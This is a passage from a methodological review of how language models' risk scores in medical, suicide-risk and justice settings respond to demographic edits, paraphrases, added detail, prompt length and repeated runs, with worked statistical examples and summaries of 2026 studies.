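The 120 tests are not independent, because the five measures describe the same answers. The flip rate was also unlikely to detect an effect on some questions. The smaller model recommended tests or a specialist for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, so nearly every flip would have required a confident yes to become a no. In the team's simulations, JSD was much better than the flip rate at detecting moderate effects.

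The result for gender is the most convincing, because 98% of the paraphrases for the gender edits matched their targets and the gender edits didn't have a larger effect than the fixed sentence either. The result for colourful language is less convincing, because those edits often rewrote more than half the text and GPT-5.2 couldn't always produce a paraphrase that changed as much. Half of these paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target, but a few fell far short, which could have made colourful language look more influential than it was.

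The team also checked that its method could detect an obvious effect by swapping the patient's gender again and asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers. These checks rule out gross errors in the method, but detecting such a large effect is little evidence that 100 descriptions are enough to detect a modest one.

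Another reanalysis used Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain. With GPT-2 Large, a very old model, the researchers compared every pair of eight groups defined by race and gender. In five of the 28 comparisons, the model's likelihood of denying treatment differed significantly between the groups. In four of those five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect.

That alone doesn't show that the effects were equally large or went in the same direction. When the researchers directly compared the signed effect of changing White men to Asian men with that of a paraphrase, they found no significant difference (p = 0.43).

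### Why beating repeat-run noise was not enough

Many researchers would check a change against the variation between repeated runs, but for MedPerturb that check would have led to a different conclusion from the comparison with a paraphrase. Yang's team tested each combination of edit, question and model against ten runs of the unchanged description. Fourteen of the 24 combinations produced more change than repetition did, including the gender swap on two of the three questions with the larger model. Twelve of those 14 did not produce more change than the matched paraphrase on any measure.

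Repeating the same prompt can't show how a model reacts to new wording. At temperature zero, for example, a model might give the same answer on every run. The noise floor would then be zero, and any edit that changed even one answer would exceed it, even if the edit only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

This check can also make a steadier model look more biased. On the question about care at home, the gender swap changed the two Llama models' answers by almost the same amount. But the larger model's answers varied less than half as much between runs, so only its change was significant.

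The drop from 14 to two probably overstates the difference between the controls, because the paraphrase test is stricter than the repeat-run test. The repeat-run test checks whether the answers to the original and edited texts differ beyond chance, while the paraphrase test checks whether the edit changes the answers more than another edit does. The tests also use different data. The repeat-run test counts ten sampled answers to each version of the text. The paraphrase test takes two of its five measures from the model's probabilities and the other three from a majority vote over three sampled answers. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how much of the drop comes from these differences.

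### A worked example with an added conviction

When a fact such as race changes, people usually want the risk score to move no more than it does after a paraphrase. The same stability would be a fault if the changed fact ought to affect the score.

Suppose researchers have 100 vignettes about different people and a model that rates each person's risk of reoffending from 0 to 10. They make two new versions of each vignette, one that adds a past conviction and one that is a matched paraphrase. The conviction changes the score by 0.9 points on average and the paraphrase by 0.7, counting rises and falls alike, so the conviction's extra effect is only 0.2 points.

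If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the test gives:

standard error = 1.0 / √100 = 0.1

t = 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.0

A one-sided test for a larger effect from the conviction gives a p-value of about 0.024. That would pass the usual 5% threshold if this were the only test. But if the researchers are testing four facts on three questions each, t must reach about 2.7 to allow for the 12 tests, and this result falls short. If the true difference is 0.2 points, they would need about 300 vignettes for an 80% chance of passing.

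The failed test doesn't show that the model ignores convictions. A 95% interval for the extra effect runs from about 0 to 0.4 points. More importantly, the test has thrown away the direction of every change. Suppose the individual changes were these:

| Change in score | Vignettes, conviction added | Vignettes, matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 18 | 7 |
| +1 | 44 | 21 |
| 0 | 30 | 45 |
| −1 | 6 | 19 |
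| −2 | 2 | 8 |
| Average size of change | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average signed change | +0.7 | 0.0 |

The conviction raised 62 scores and lowered eight, while the paraphrase raised 28 and lowered 27. The signed differences between the two sets of changes average 0.7 and, if the sets are unrelated, have a standard deviation of about 1.35. This gives a t of about 5.2, far above the corrected threshold, so the conviction clearly does affect the model's scores.

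Signed changes work better here because averaging them mostly cancels out the effects of wording. Suppose a fact adds 0.3 points to every score and wording moves scores up or down by about one point. The typical size of the change, measured as a root mean square, is √(0.3² + 1²), or 1.04 points, which is hard to distinguish from the 1.00 that wording produces alone. The average signed change is 0.3 points, and with 100 vignettes its standard error is about 0.1.

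A significant signed result doesn't make each person's score reliable. In the example, 55 of the 100 scores changed when the researchers reworded the reports without changing any facts, so a person's score could still be a point or two higher or lower because of the report's wording.

A standardised effect can be large even when scores change little. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as simulated survey respondents, notes that dividing the average change by the spread of the changes gives a large number whenever a model shifts everyone by the same small amount. A rise of 0.1 points in every vignette would be extremely consistent but would rarely matter to a probation officer. Researchers should therefore also report the change in points.

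### Direction in DiscrimEval and occupational biographies

Yang's team also reanalysed DiscrimEval, the set of 70 decisions that Anthropic tested on Claude 2.0. Using the two Llama models, they compared a 60-year-old White man with 14 other profiles that differed from his in gender, race or age. None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures with either model.

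The man's demographic details had sizeable effects on the larger model's decisions. Changing his race to Black raised the log odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average. Changing his gender to non-binary raised them by 0.70, and making him 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. These effects broadly resemble the original results for Claude 2.0.

The reanalysis compared only the size of the changes, much like the failed test in the worked example. The researchers explain that their regression is less suited to profiles that are separate categories, but they could still have averaged the signed changes for each profile and compared them with the signed changes after a paraphrase. If the effects of an arbitrary paraphrase mostly cancel out across 70 decisions, an average shift of 1.00 would be hard to attribute to wording. For instance, if the individual shifts had a standard deviation of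 2, that average would be about four standard errors from zero.

JSD can also understate a shift when the model is already close to certain. A rise of 1.00 in log odds gives a JSD of 0.041 if the probability of a yes starts at 0.50, but only 0.005 if it starts at 0.95. In the original study, rewriting the prompts in several styles changed the size of Claude 2.0's biases but not their direction. The reanalysis therefore shows only that demographic edits didn't move the Llama models' answers detectably more than paraphrases did. The edits could still have shifted answers in a consistent direction, and as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the reanalysis doesn't contradict the result for Claude 2.0.

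Comparing flip rates would also have missed the bias against women that Young and Matthews found in DeepSeek's triage ratings, because the bias appeared only in the direction of the changes.

When Yang and colleagues did test direction, they found a clear effect. They asked two versions of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, to identify the profession of each person in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset. Compared with a paraphrase, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.49 in the larger version and about 0.52 in the smaller one.

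The larger version's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher after the gender swap than after the paraphrase. Most biographies make the profession obvious, so the model gives one answer a probability close to 100%, and a shift of half a unit can't change that answer. If the model instead gave "professor" a probability of 50%, the same shift would reduce it to about 38%. The bias would therefore matter mainly for people whose descriptions are ambiguous, and risk assessments include many such people.

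This experiment also had about 45 times as many texts as the MedPerturb reanalysis, which may partly explain why it showed a clear gender effect and the reanalysis showed none. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's flip rate was no longer significantly higher than after a paraphrase, but the signed effect was as clear as before.

### Other controls for wording

There is no known published reply to Yang and colleagues, but other 2026 research uses similar controls. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested whether language models show less stereotyping in other languages than in English. Translation changes the wording as well as the language, so Kumar first measured how much the scores changed when English sentences were translated into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. The average score fell by 0.030 in Hindi, compared with a typical change of 0.008 from rewording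 the English.

To test the fall, Kumar compared each sentence with its original and kept the sign of the change. Kumar then reversed the signs at random 20,000 times to see how often chance alone would give an average as large as the real one. Under this test, eight of the ten models had a reliable fall in Hindi and none did in Spanish. A researcher could use the same test on risk scores from before and after a conviction is added.

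A paraphrase isn't always the closest control, because it may change words other than those that state the fact. Kohankhaki and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that some apparent bias comes from writers' habit of mentioning a group only when it seems unusual. English writers use "Black president" more readily than "White president", so the second phrase may be unusual to a model for reasons unrelated to its treatment of White people. A paraphrase that replaces "somewhat" with "fairly" elsewhere in the text wouldn't reveal this.

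One solution is to put a harmless word in the same place. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) reports a test of five models in which "White", "Black" or "standing" was added to otherwise identical text. Adding "Black" raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.102, and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The effect of "Black" is therefore unlikely to come simply from adding a word, though a single control word can't represent every harmless insertion.

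Bellibatlu and colleagues include two further controls in their test design. One gives the patient an irrelevant attribute, such as an eye colour, where the demographic description would go. The other uses an invented nationality to check whether the model is just reacting to a rare word. They recommend treating a difference between groups as credible only if it is larger than the change from each control and from an exact repeat.

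### Limits of the paraphrase test

A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which is a particular problem in medicine because a slight change of emphasis can suggest a different illness. One of Yang's examples is a long rewrite of the question about arm pain after sneezing. The original question is whether the woman should be worried. The rewrite adds a question about whether to "consider this urgent" and a description of the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab". A model that changed its advice in response might be reacting to more than the wording.

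Such mistakes usually make the paraphrases look more disruptive than a truly harmless edit, so a real effect of the changed fact becomes harder to detect, as Yang and colleagues point out. Independent readers can check the edits, but they may miss some mistakes. Klein's study used GPT-OSS-120B to add or remove negative words in product reviews without changing the opinion. Two judging models accepted only 58% of these edits. Two other models then judged that 12% and 22% of the accepted edits still changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or were broken text.

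The samples were also small enough that a test can miss a real effect, with 100 descriptions in MedPerturb, 70 decisions in DiscrimEval and 50 patients in Q-Pain. Kumar measured this risk by adding shifts of known size to data that had none. With about 360 sentences, the test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of trials, but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Yang's simulations show which measures are more sensitive, but they don't set an upper limit on the gender effect in MedPerturb. Setting that limit would take an equivalence test like the one Vohra and Ravikiran used for hiring, with a margin chosen in advance.

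Yang's team tested only open models, most of which were old by late 2026. The method's most sensitive measures need the model's probabilities, which companies don't provide for some leading models, including Claude. Researchers can still measure signed changes with those models by asking for numerical ratings and averaging several runs.

The team also chose edits that mostly shouldn't affect the answer, such as gender, race and writing style. They didn't test a past suicide attempt, a conviction or the loss of a home.

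## Added detail and the length of the prompt

A matched paraphrase keeps a description at about its original length, but real records get longer over time. A probation officer adds case notes every week, and someone in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. A longer prompt can differ from a shorter one in how many words and facts it contains, how relevant the facts are, and how far they are from the question. If the risk score also changes, any of these differences could be the cause.

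A researcher could use the vignette about the sleepless electrician to separate the effects of prompt length, the number of facts, their relevance to suicide risk, and the distance between the story and the question. Repeating every sentence about him adds words but no facts. Adding his eye colour and favourite season also adds facts, but none that bear on suicide. Adding a previous suicide attempt introduces a relevant fact. To change only the distance, the researcher could put a page about local bus services before the story in one version and between the story and the question in another. Most studies change at least two of these factors at once.

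### The psychiatric audit

Panda and colleagues ran the most direct test of added detail in risk scoring. They generated 50 synthetic psychiatric patients with 15 clinical features each, such as diagnosis, age, hours of sleep and weekly alcohol intake, and asked models for a hospitalisation risk score. They then added up to 50 supposedly irrelevant facts in random batches of five, which gave 11 descriptions of each patient. Four models scored every description five times under each of four prompt styles:

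4 models × 4 prompts × 50 patients × 11 descriptions × 5 runs = 44,000 runs

The team's measure of instability compares averages of five runs:

instability = |average score with added facts − average score without them|

Like a flip rate, this measure ignores direction, so it can't show whether added detail makes patients look more or less at risk.

The abstract reports a statistically significant increase "across all models and prompts", but the results table shows a more mixed picture. For each pair of model and prompt, the researchers tested whether instability rose as the facts accumulated. A Bonferroni correction for 11 tests per model lowered the significance threshold to about 0.004. These are the p-values for the trend:

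| Model | Neutral | Logical | Human impact | Clinical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.673 | 0.005 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.183 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

Eight of the 16 trends are significant at the corrected threshold, and ten at the usual 0.05. Four of the eight are for GPT-4o mini, and none are for Gemini. The paper hypothesises that instability rises, so its p-values may be one-sided. In that case, Claude's p-value of 0.999 would mean that its scores moved closer to their starting point as facts were added. The table gives no slopes, so the size of the changes is unclear. Newer versions have since replaced all four models.

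The added facts include exercise, relationship status, religion and volunteering, all of which could plausibly affect a psychiatric patient's prospects. A random batch of five facts would contain at least one of these four about 35% of the time, and the longest descriptions contain all four. Part of the rise in instability could therefore be warranted.

### The jump after the first five facts

Instability rose most in every model when the researchers added the first five facts. Panda and colleagues conclude that models are especially sensitive to the first irrelevant details, and that most real clinical records may already contain enough of them to make models unreliable. But their measure would show a jump even if the added facts had no effect.

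For the original description, instability is zero by definition, because the measure compares an average with itself. Every later value compares averages from two separate sets of runs. These differ by chance, and the absolute value makes every chance difference positive. The paper doesn't include the following calculation, which assumes that single runs vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

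standard deviation of a five-run average = 1 / √5 ≈ 0.45

standard deviation of the difference between two averages = √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63

average absolute difference = 0.63 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.50

Instability would therefore go from 0 to about 0.5 with the first batch and stay there. The paper reports the same general pattern, a jump followed by a much slower rise or a plateau. How much of the real jump comes from noise depends on how much each model's answers varied between runs. Scoring the original descriptions another five times would have allowed a direct comparison, but the 44,000 runs don't include a second set.

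The later slope is better evidence. If the noise stays the same, it adds as much to the measure at five facts as at 50, so it can't create an upward trend between them. The paper's equations also define instability only for the enlarged descriptions, which should keep the artificial zero out of the trend. GPT-4o mini's consistent slope therefore suggests that, as facts accumulated, either its scores moved further from the original ones or its answers became less consistent from run to run.

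A flat slope is weaker evidence of stability, because the noise also hides small shifts. Under the same assumptions, the measure would respond like this:

| True shift in the score | Average measured instability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 1.03 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 |

If the true shift grew from 0 to 0.3 points as facts accumulated, the measured instability would rise by only 0.06.

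The five repeats make it possible to correct for this without new runs. For each patient and number of added facts, researchers can calculate:

corrected squared shift = (difference between the averages)² − s₀²/5 − sₜ²/5

Here s₀ and sₜ are the standard deviations of the five runs before and after the addition. If the added facts have no effect, the result averages about zero over many patients. The average signed difference would then show whether the extra detail tends to raise or lower the score.

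### How prompt style changed the results

All four prompts told the models to leave out baseline risk, but they differed in tone. The neutral prompt asked only for a numerical risk score. The logical prompt asked for formal reasoning about causes, the human impact prompt emphasised personal consequences and vulnerability, and the clinical judgement prompt told the model to act as a clinical expert.

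On average, instability was highest with the logical prompt and lowest with the clinical judgement prompt. At the corrected significance threshold, only the logical prompt differed significantly from the neutral one. It changed the overall level of instability in Claude and Gemini, and the slope in Claude and GPT-4o mini. Llama showed no significant difference between prompts at that threshold.

The researchers suggest that the logical prompt increased instability because it made the models give every feature a numerical weight. The weights had to add up exactly to the score, so a weight of −0.1 for coffee drinking had to lower the score by 0.1. But the clinical judgement prompt also required exact sums, so this requirement can't be the whole explanation.

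The logical prompt may also have made some models' answers vary more between runs. This noise would raise the instability measure by the same amount at every number of added facts, so it would not change the slope. Gemini's results fit this pattern, with a large difference in level and no significant difference in slope. A hospital that mistook such noise for a reaction to irrelevant facts might rewrite its prompt when it needed to average more runs.

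### Risk points for coffee and litter

The models also had to state how much each feature contributed to the score and why. In many answers, they gave irrelevant facts weights similar to those for age, socioeconomic status or even the patient's diagnosis. Examples include −0.2 for liking vegetables, −0.2 for a favourite sport and −0.1 for drinking coffee.

Some of the explanations sounded clinical but contained a moral judgement. Donating blood lowered one patient's score by 0.2 because it showed "engagement in health-promoting activities", and picking up litter lowered another's by 0.1 as a healthy lifestyle choice. Using public transport added 0.1 for possible isolation. Having a driving licence added 0.5 as a possible barrier to care, although a licence normally makes it easier to reach a clinic. The size and sometimes the direction of these weights varied from patient to patient.

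Panda and her co-authors point out that they could not confirm that the stated weights reflected what moved the scores. A partial check would be to delete the line about coffee and score the patient again. If the average didn't rise by about 0.1, the explanation would be wrong, at least about coffee's effect on that score.

### Longer prompts with the same facts

The audit added words and facts together, so it can't show the effect of length alone. No known experiment lengthens a description of a person with neutral text and asks for a numerical risk score. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lengthened mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks without changing the information needed to solve them.

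In the first test, unrelated essays were inserted between the facts and the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could still find the facts but used them less well. At a length of about 30,000 word fragments, it could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell for both small models they tested, Llama and Mistral 7B. They then moved the spaces in front of the facts, so that the question always came immediately after the facts. At 30,000 spaces, accuracy was still as much as 20% lower for Llama and 17% lower for Mistral, so distance from the question wasn't the only cause.

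In another version, the researchers blocked the models from processing the filler but left the facts and the question in the same positions, far apart. Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 62.8% to 41.7%, so distance can lower accuracy even without distracting text to process.

Filler reduced the accuracy of larger commercial models much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by only one percentage point, and Gemini 2.0 scored 6.2 points higher on the mathematics problems than with no filler. The results show that prompt length can affect answers even when the facts stay the same. They don't show how much it affects risk scores from current models, because all the models tested are now old and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem isn't the same as a shift in a risk score.

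An earlier study, *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), used copies of the relevant paragraphs as filler, so models didn't have to search for the facts or ignore unrelated text. Some still reasoned less well as the input grew. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on legal questions with added filler sentences and found that the filler changed which model did best. The model that does best on short vignettes may therefore not be the best choice for long case files.

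Du and colleagues suggest that a model that loses accuracy in long prompts should first copy out the relevant facts, then answer in a new, shorter prompt that contains only those facts and the question. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. In risk assessment, the copying step would be harder to trust, because the model would have to decide which parts of a person's life are relevant before scoring that person's risk.

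### One relevant fact or one irrelevant sentence

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, separated the effects of relevance and length in much shorter texts. They used 15 medical scoring systems with fixed rules. One, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke. A score of two or more means high risk.

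Sometimes the result is certain even when facts are missing. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so no other fact can change the category. Someone with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could have one to four points. Learning that this person is under 75 would narrow the range to between one and three, but the category would still be uncertain.

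The researchers showed models one patient of each type and asked whose category was already certain. They then added either a relevant fact or an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about eight word fragments, to one of the two descriptions. Neither addition changed the correct answer. To measure which way it pulled the model, they calculated:

pull = error rate with text added to the uncertain case − error rate with text added to the certain case

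A positive result means that the addition drew the model towards the patient who received it. These are the results for three of the five models, in percentage points:

| Model | Relevant fact, no reasoning | Irrelevant sentence, no reasoning | Relevant fact, with reasoning | Irrelevant sentence, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +29 | −21 | +3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17 | −17 | +19 | −1 |
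| Qwen3.5-27B | +27 | −36 | +19 | −10 |

Without written reasoning, adding a relevant fact made a case look more settled, while adding an irrelevant sentence made it look less settled. With reasoning, the effect of irrelevant text mostly disappeared, but most models still tended to choose the case with the extra relevant fact. GPT-5.5 made too few errors with reasoning to show whether any bias remained.

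These opposite effects could cancel out in an ordinary test of prompt length. If a longer case file contains both more relevant facts and more padding, a model might look stable because it is making two errors in opposite directions. In the experiment, models judged whether they had enough information rather than scoring risk, so the results are only indirect evidence about scoring. Forcing models to choose between two cases may also have exaggerated the effect, because direct comparisons tend to make them rely more on superficial cues.

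### Copied text and AI summaries in hospital records

Hospital records contain a lot of copied text, and removing it seems to do little harm. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) describes a method that shortened the notes of liver transplant patients by 24% and those of obstetric patients by 31%. A model's accuracy in extracting facts from the notes changed by less than one percentage point in either group. Removing random passages of the same total length gave worse results.

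*MedicalBench* (2026) likewise found almost no relationship between the length of a note and GPT-5's accuracy at extracting medical concepts from it (a correlation of 0.02). The notes varied naturally in length, so the long ones may have differed in other ways that made up for their length. Extraction is also easier than risk assessment, because the model only has to find each fact, not decide how much it should count.

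The content of added text can matter more than its length. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, lengthened the records of 300 hospital admissions to as much as double their original length and had models summarise each patient's stay. Adding copied notes or standard template text made little difference. Adding AI-written summaries of the earlier notes lowered the final summary's accuracy rating by 0.47 points on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with adding random snippets of copied text of the same length in the same places. This effect was about half as large as the variation between repeated runs of a single summary.

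The researchers also had a model reword some of the copied notes without changing their content. The rewording had no detectable effect, so the harm apparently came from what the AI summaries included or left out, not from their style.

Their other experiment is closer to a single-fact change. They added one unsupported diagnosis, described only as a possibility, to a patient's notes. When the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, the addition caused it to appear in the main model's summary 24.6% of the time. The usual measures of summary quality didn't detect the difference. If another model then scored the patient's risk from the summary, it would have no information showing that the diagnosis began as an unsupported guess.

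An irrelevant sentence can also do much more harm if it points towards a wrong answer. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote distracting sentences for medical exam questions, each aimed at a specific wrong option. A method that found and blocked the most suspicious sentence raised accuracy on these questions by 16.7 to 22.8 percentage points across three models, but lowered it by about two points on questions with no distractor. Tests that add random facts such as eye colour may therefore underestimate how much one misleading sentence in a real file could change a score.

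### Suicidal statements deep in a conversation

Conversations are a harder test because they grow through exchanges on many subjects. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) placed 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

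The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines the share of suicidal statements that a model or clinician flags with the share of their flags that are correct. F1 fell in every model family as the conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns, but eight of the nine commercial models still outperformed them at 200 turns.

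The team tested 12 of the best models in conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The decline depended on what the earlier conversation contained, not on length alone, and was largest in adversarial conversations. In therapy conversations, repeating the instructions raised the typical model's F1 by 0.12 and recovered 89% of the loss. The repetition added no information about the person, which suggests that much of the loss there came from the instructions being far back in the conversation.

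The study measured yes-or-no detection, not risk scores. A model that still detects a suicidal statement after 200 turns might rate the person's risk two points lower than it would have at the start. It could also miss the statement but give a high score because of something else the person said.

A smaller study, *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), kept the person's disclosures the same and changed how the models received them. The researchers wrote eight fictional conversations in which a person's suicide risk rose over five messages, and tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on them. The chatbots recommended suitable real-world help in time in 21 of 24 cases (87.5%) when they received all the messages so far in one new prompt, but in 12 of 24 (50%) when the same messages arrived one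 by one in a live conversation.

The live conversation also contained the chatbot's own earlier replies, and only the combined prompt included an instruction to consider all the information provided. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of length, arrangement and instructions. The gap also varied between chatbots. Doubao did 87.5 percentage points worse in live conversation, while ChatGPT did slightly better.

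The combined prompt may also have made the chatbots more likely to identify suicide risk in general, even where there was none. In conversations about severe distress without suicidal intent, they wrongly identified a suicide risk in 21.7% of replies to the combined prompts, compared with 18.3% in live conversations and 11.7% when they saw only the latest message. These rates are imprecise because they come from only four distress conversations.

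### Relevant facts that arrive late

A model can also be wrong to keep the same score as a conversation gets longer. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rate how urgently emergency patients needed care at five points in a conversation with a nurse. The models gave their first rating after four turns, which covered the patient's main complaint. Later turns added medical history and vital signs.

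The researchers measured agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with larger penalties for larger mistakes. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given complete written records. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and their scores did not improve significantly as the conversations went on. On a sample of 50 conversations where the models could give their judgement at any point, the best model scored 0.295. Three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same conversations, and generally waited longer than the models before deciding.

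Deleting later parts of the conversation barely changed the models' agreement with the correct answer, but deleting the main complaint did. The researchers conclude that models settle on a judgement from the opening turns. However, when they moved the complaint to the end, agreement returned to its usual level once the models had read the whole conversation. This suggests the models relied heavily on the complaint wherever it appeared.

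Overall agreement can also stay the same while individual ratings change in opposite directions. The probabilities that four of the models gave to each urgency level show that their judgements did change. On average, the later facts made these judgements worse. By the end of the conversation, the probability of the correct level had typically fallen to between a half and a sixth of its value after the complaint.

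Adding filler to a description and checking that the score stays put wouldn't reveal a problem like this. Suppose the electrician scores 4, and still scores 4 after a researcher adds two pages of routine appointment notes. The model looks stable. But a previous suicide attempt might raise his score from 4 to 7 in the short version and only from 4 to 5 in the long one. To detect this, a researcher needs all four versions:

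dilution = (rise caused by the fact in the short text) − (rise caused by the same fact in the long text)

Here the dilution is 3 − 1, or two points. The hospital notes that Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues edited may show this effect, because changes in vital signs moved the predicted risk in the expected direction less often in full notes than in short templates. But the full notes also contained more relevant facts, which could justify a smaller response to any one vital sign. Padding that adds nothing about the patient would rule out that explanation. Placing it before the notes in one version and after them in another would show whether the notes' distance from the question also matters.

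## Repeated runs and changes of model version

A risk score can change even when the description is identical, sometimes because of chance within one model version and sometimes because a new version has replaced the old one.

Even at temperature zero, tiny rounding differences can change a model's answer. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large language model performs billions of such additions for every word fragment.

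Other people's requests can change the order of the arithmetic. Servers usually process several users' prompts together in a batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, and the software may split up its sums differently when the batch size changes. The same vignette can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at busy and quiet times, which may be enough to decide a close call between 4 and 5. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, identify varying server load as the main reason for inconsistent answers.

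*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the arithmetic can also change the model's probabilities, so reading the score from them doesn't avoid the problem. But a probability would usually move only slightly, while a whole-number rating can jump by a full point.

Gemini 3 Flash gave very consistent results in Young and Matthews's repeat test, but other services may not. Vohra and Ravikiran report that they couldn't control the randomness added by two of the services they used.

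Software can prevent batch size from affecting the arithmetic, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its implementation. A hospital that runs its own model can accept the slowdown, while one that uses a company's hosted model depends on what the company offers. A hospital using a hosted model should also spread its test runs over several days, because ten runs within a minute may all happen under similar server load, which would make the noise floor look lower than it is.

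### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging several runs reduces noise, but it doesn't correct a model that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. For k runs per case, the error breaks down roughly like this:

average squared error = offset² + case-by-case disagreement² + run noise² / k

The offset is the average difference between the model's scores and the reference scores. Case-by-case disagreement is the difference that remains after removing the offset and the noise. More runs reduce only the noise.

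Averaging repeated runs can leave most of a model's error in place. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays by Brazilian students three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below the human markers on average. After averaging its three runs, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 243 points. Across the 12 models, a single run varied by about 43 points. If Sonnet 4.6 varied by a similar amount, averaging an unlimited number of runs would reduce its error only to about 242 points.

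Changing the temperature had a similarly limited effect. Lowering it from 0.7 to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model, but moved no model's average mark by more than nine points.

*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, from March 2025, tested how ChatGPT-4o rated the appropriateness of 48 replies to suicidal people. Its ratings on separate runs had a correlation of 0.98, but it rated 40 of the replies higher than experts did. The model was rating replies rather than anyone's risk, but a risk score could be just as repeatable and differ just as much from expert judgement.

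### Youth crisis transcripts under nine settings

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* tested repeatability on transcripts of real conversations between the German crisis text line krisenchat and 100 girls and young women aged 14 to 25. Four trained counsellors had rated the transcripts on a 16-item scale of suicide risk factors, and the sample included 25 people at each of four risk levels.

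The team asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that newer ones have long since surpassed, a yes-or-no question about each risk factor. They used three temperatures and three kinds of prompt, with 30 repeats of each combination, for 432,000 answers in all. The zero-shot prompt had no examples, the few-shot prompt included them, and the chain-of-thought prompt instructed the model to reason step by step.

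The researchers measured agreement between repeats on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They then took a majority vote over the 30 answers to each question and compared the resulting risk level with the counsellors' level. These are the results for the high-risk category:

| Prompt | Temperature | Agreement between repeats | High-risk cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
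| Zero-shot | 1 | 0.88 | 5% |
| Few-shot | 0 | 0.96 | 48% |
| Few-shot | 1 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0 | 0.94 | 23% |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 0.50 | 23% |

The most repeatable setting was close to useless for finding people at high risk. In the very-high-risk category, it was perfectly repeatable but found only 6% of cases. It consistently placed about half of the people at moderate or greater risk in the low-risk group. The least repeatable setting in the table found the most high-risk cases, perhaps because the majority vote cancelled out much of its noise. With only 25 high-risk cases, the difference between 48% and 62% could be due to chance, but the gap between either figure and 5% is too large for that.

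Higher temperatures reduced agreement most with chain-of-thought prompts. Agreement for the moderate-risk category fell from 0.98 at temperature 0 to 0.27 at temperature 1. In one answer, the model wrote that a patient had confirmed a suicide plan, then concluded that the patient had expressed no explicit current suicidal thoughts. It correctly identified suicidal thoughts in another case with similar input and the same settings.

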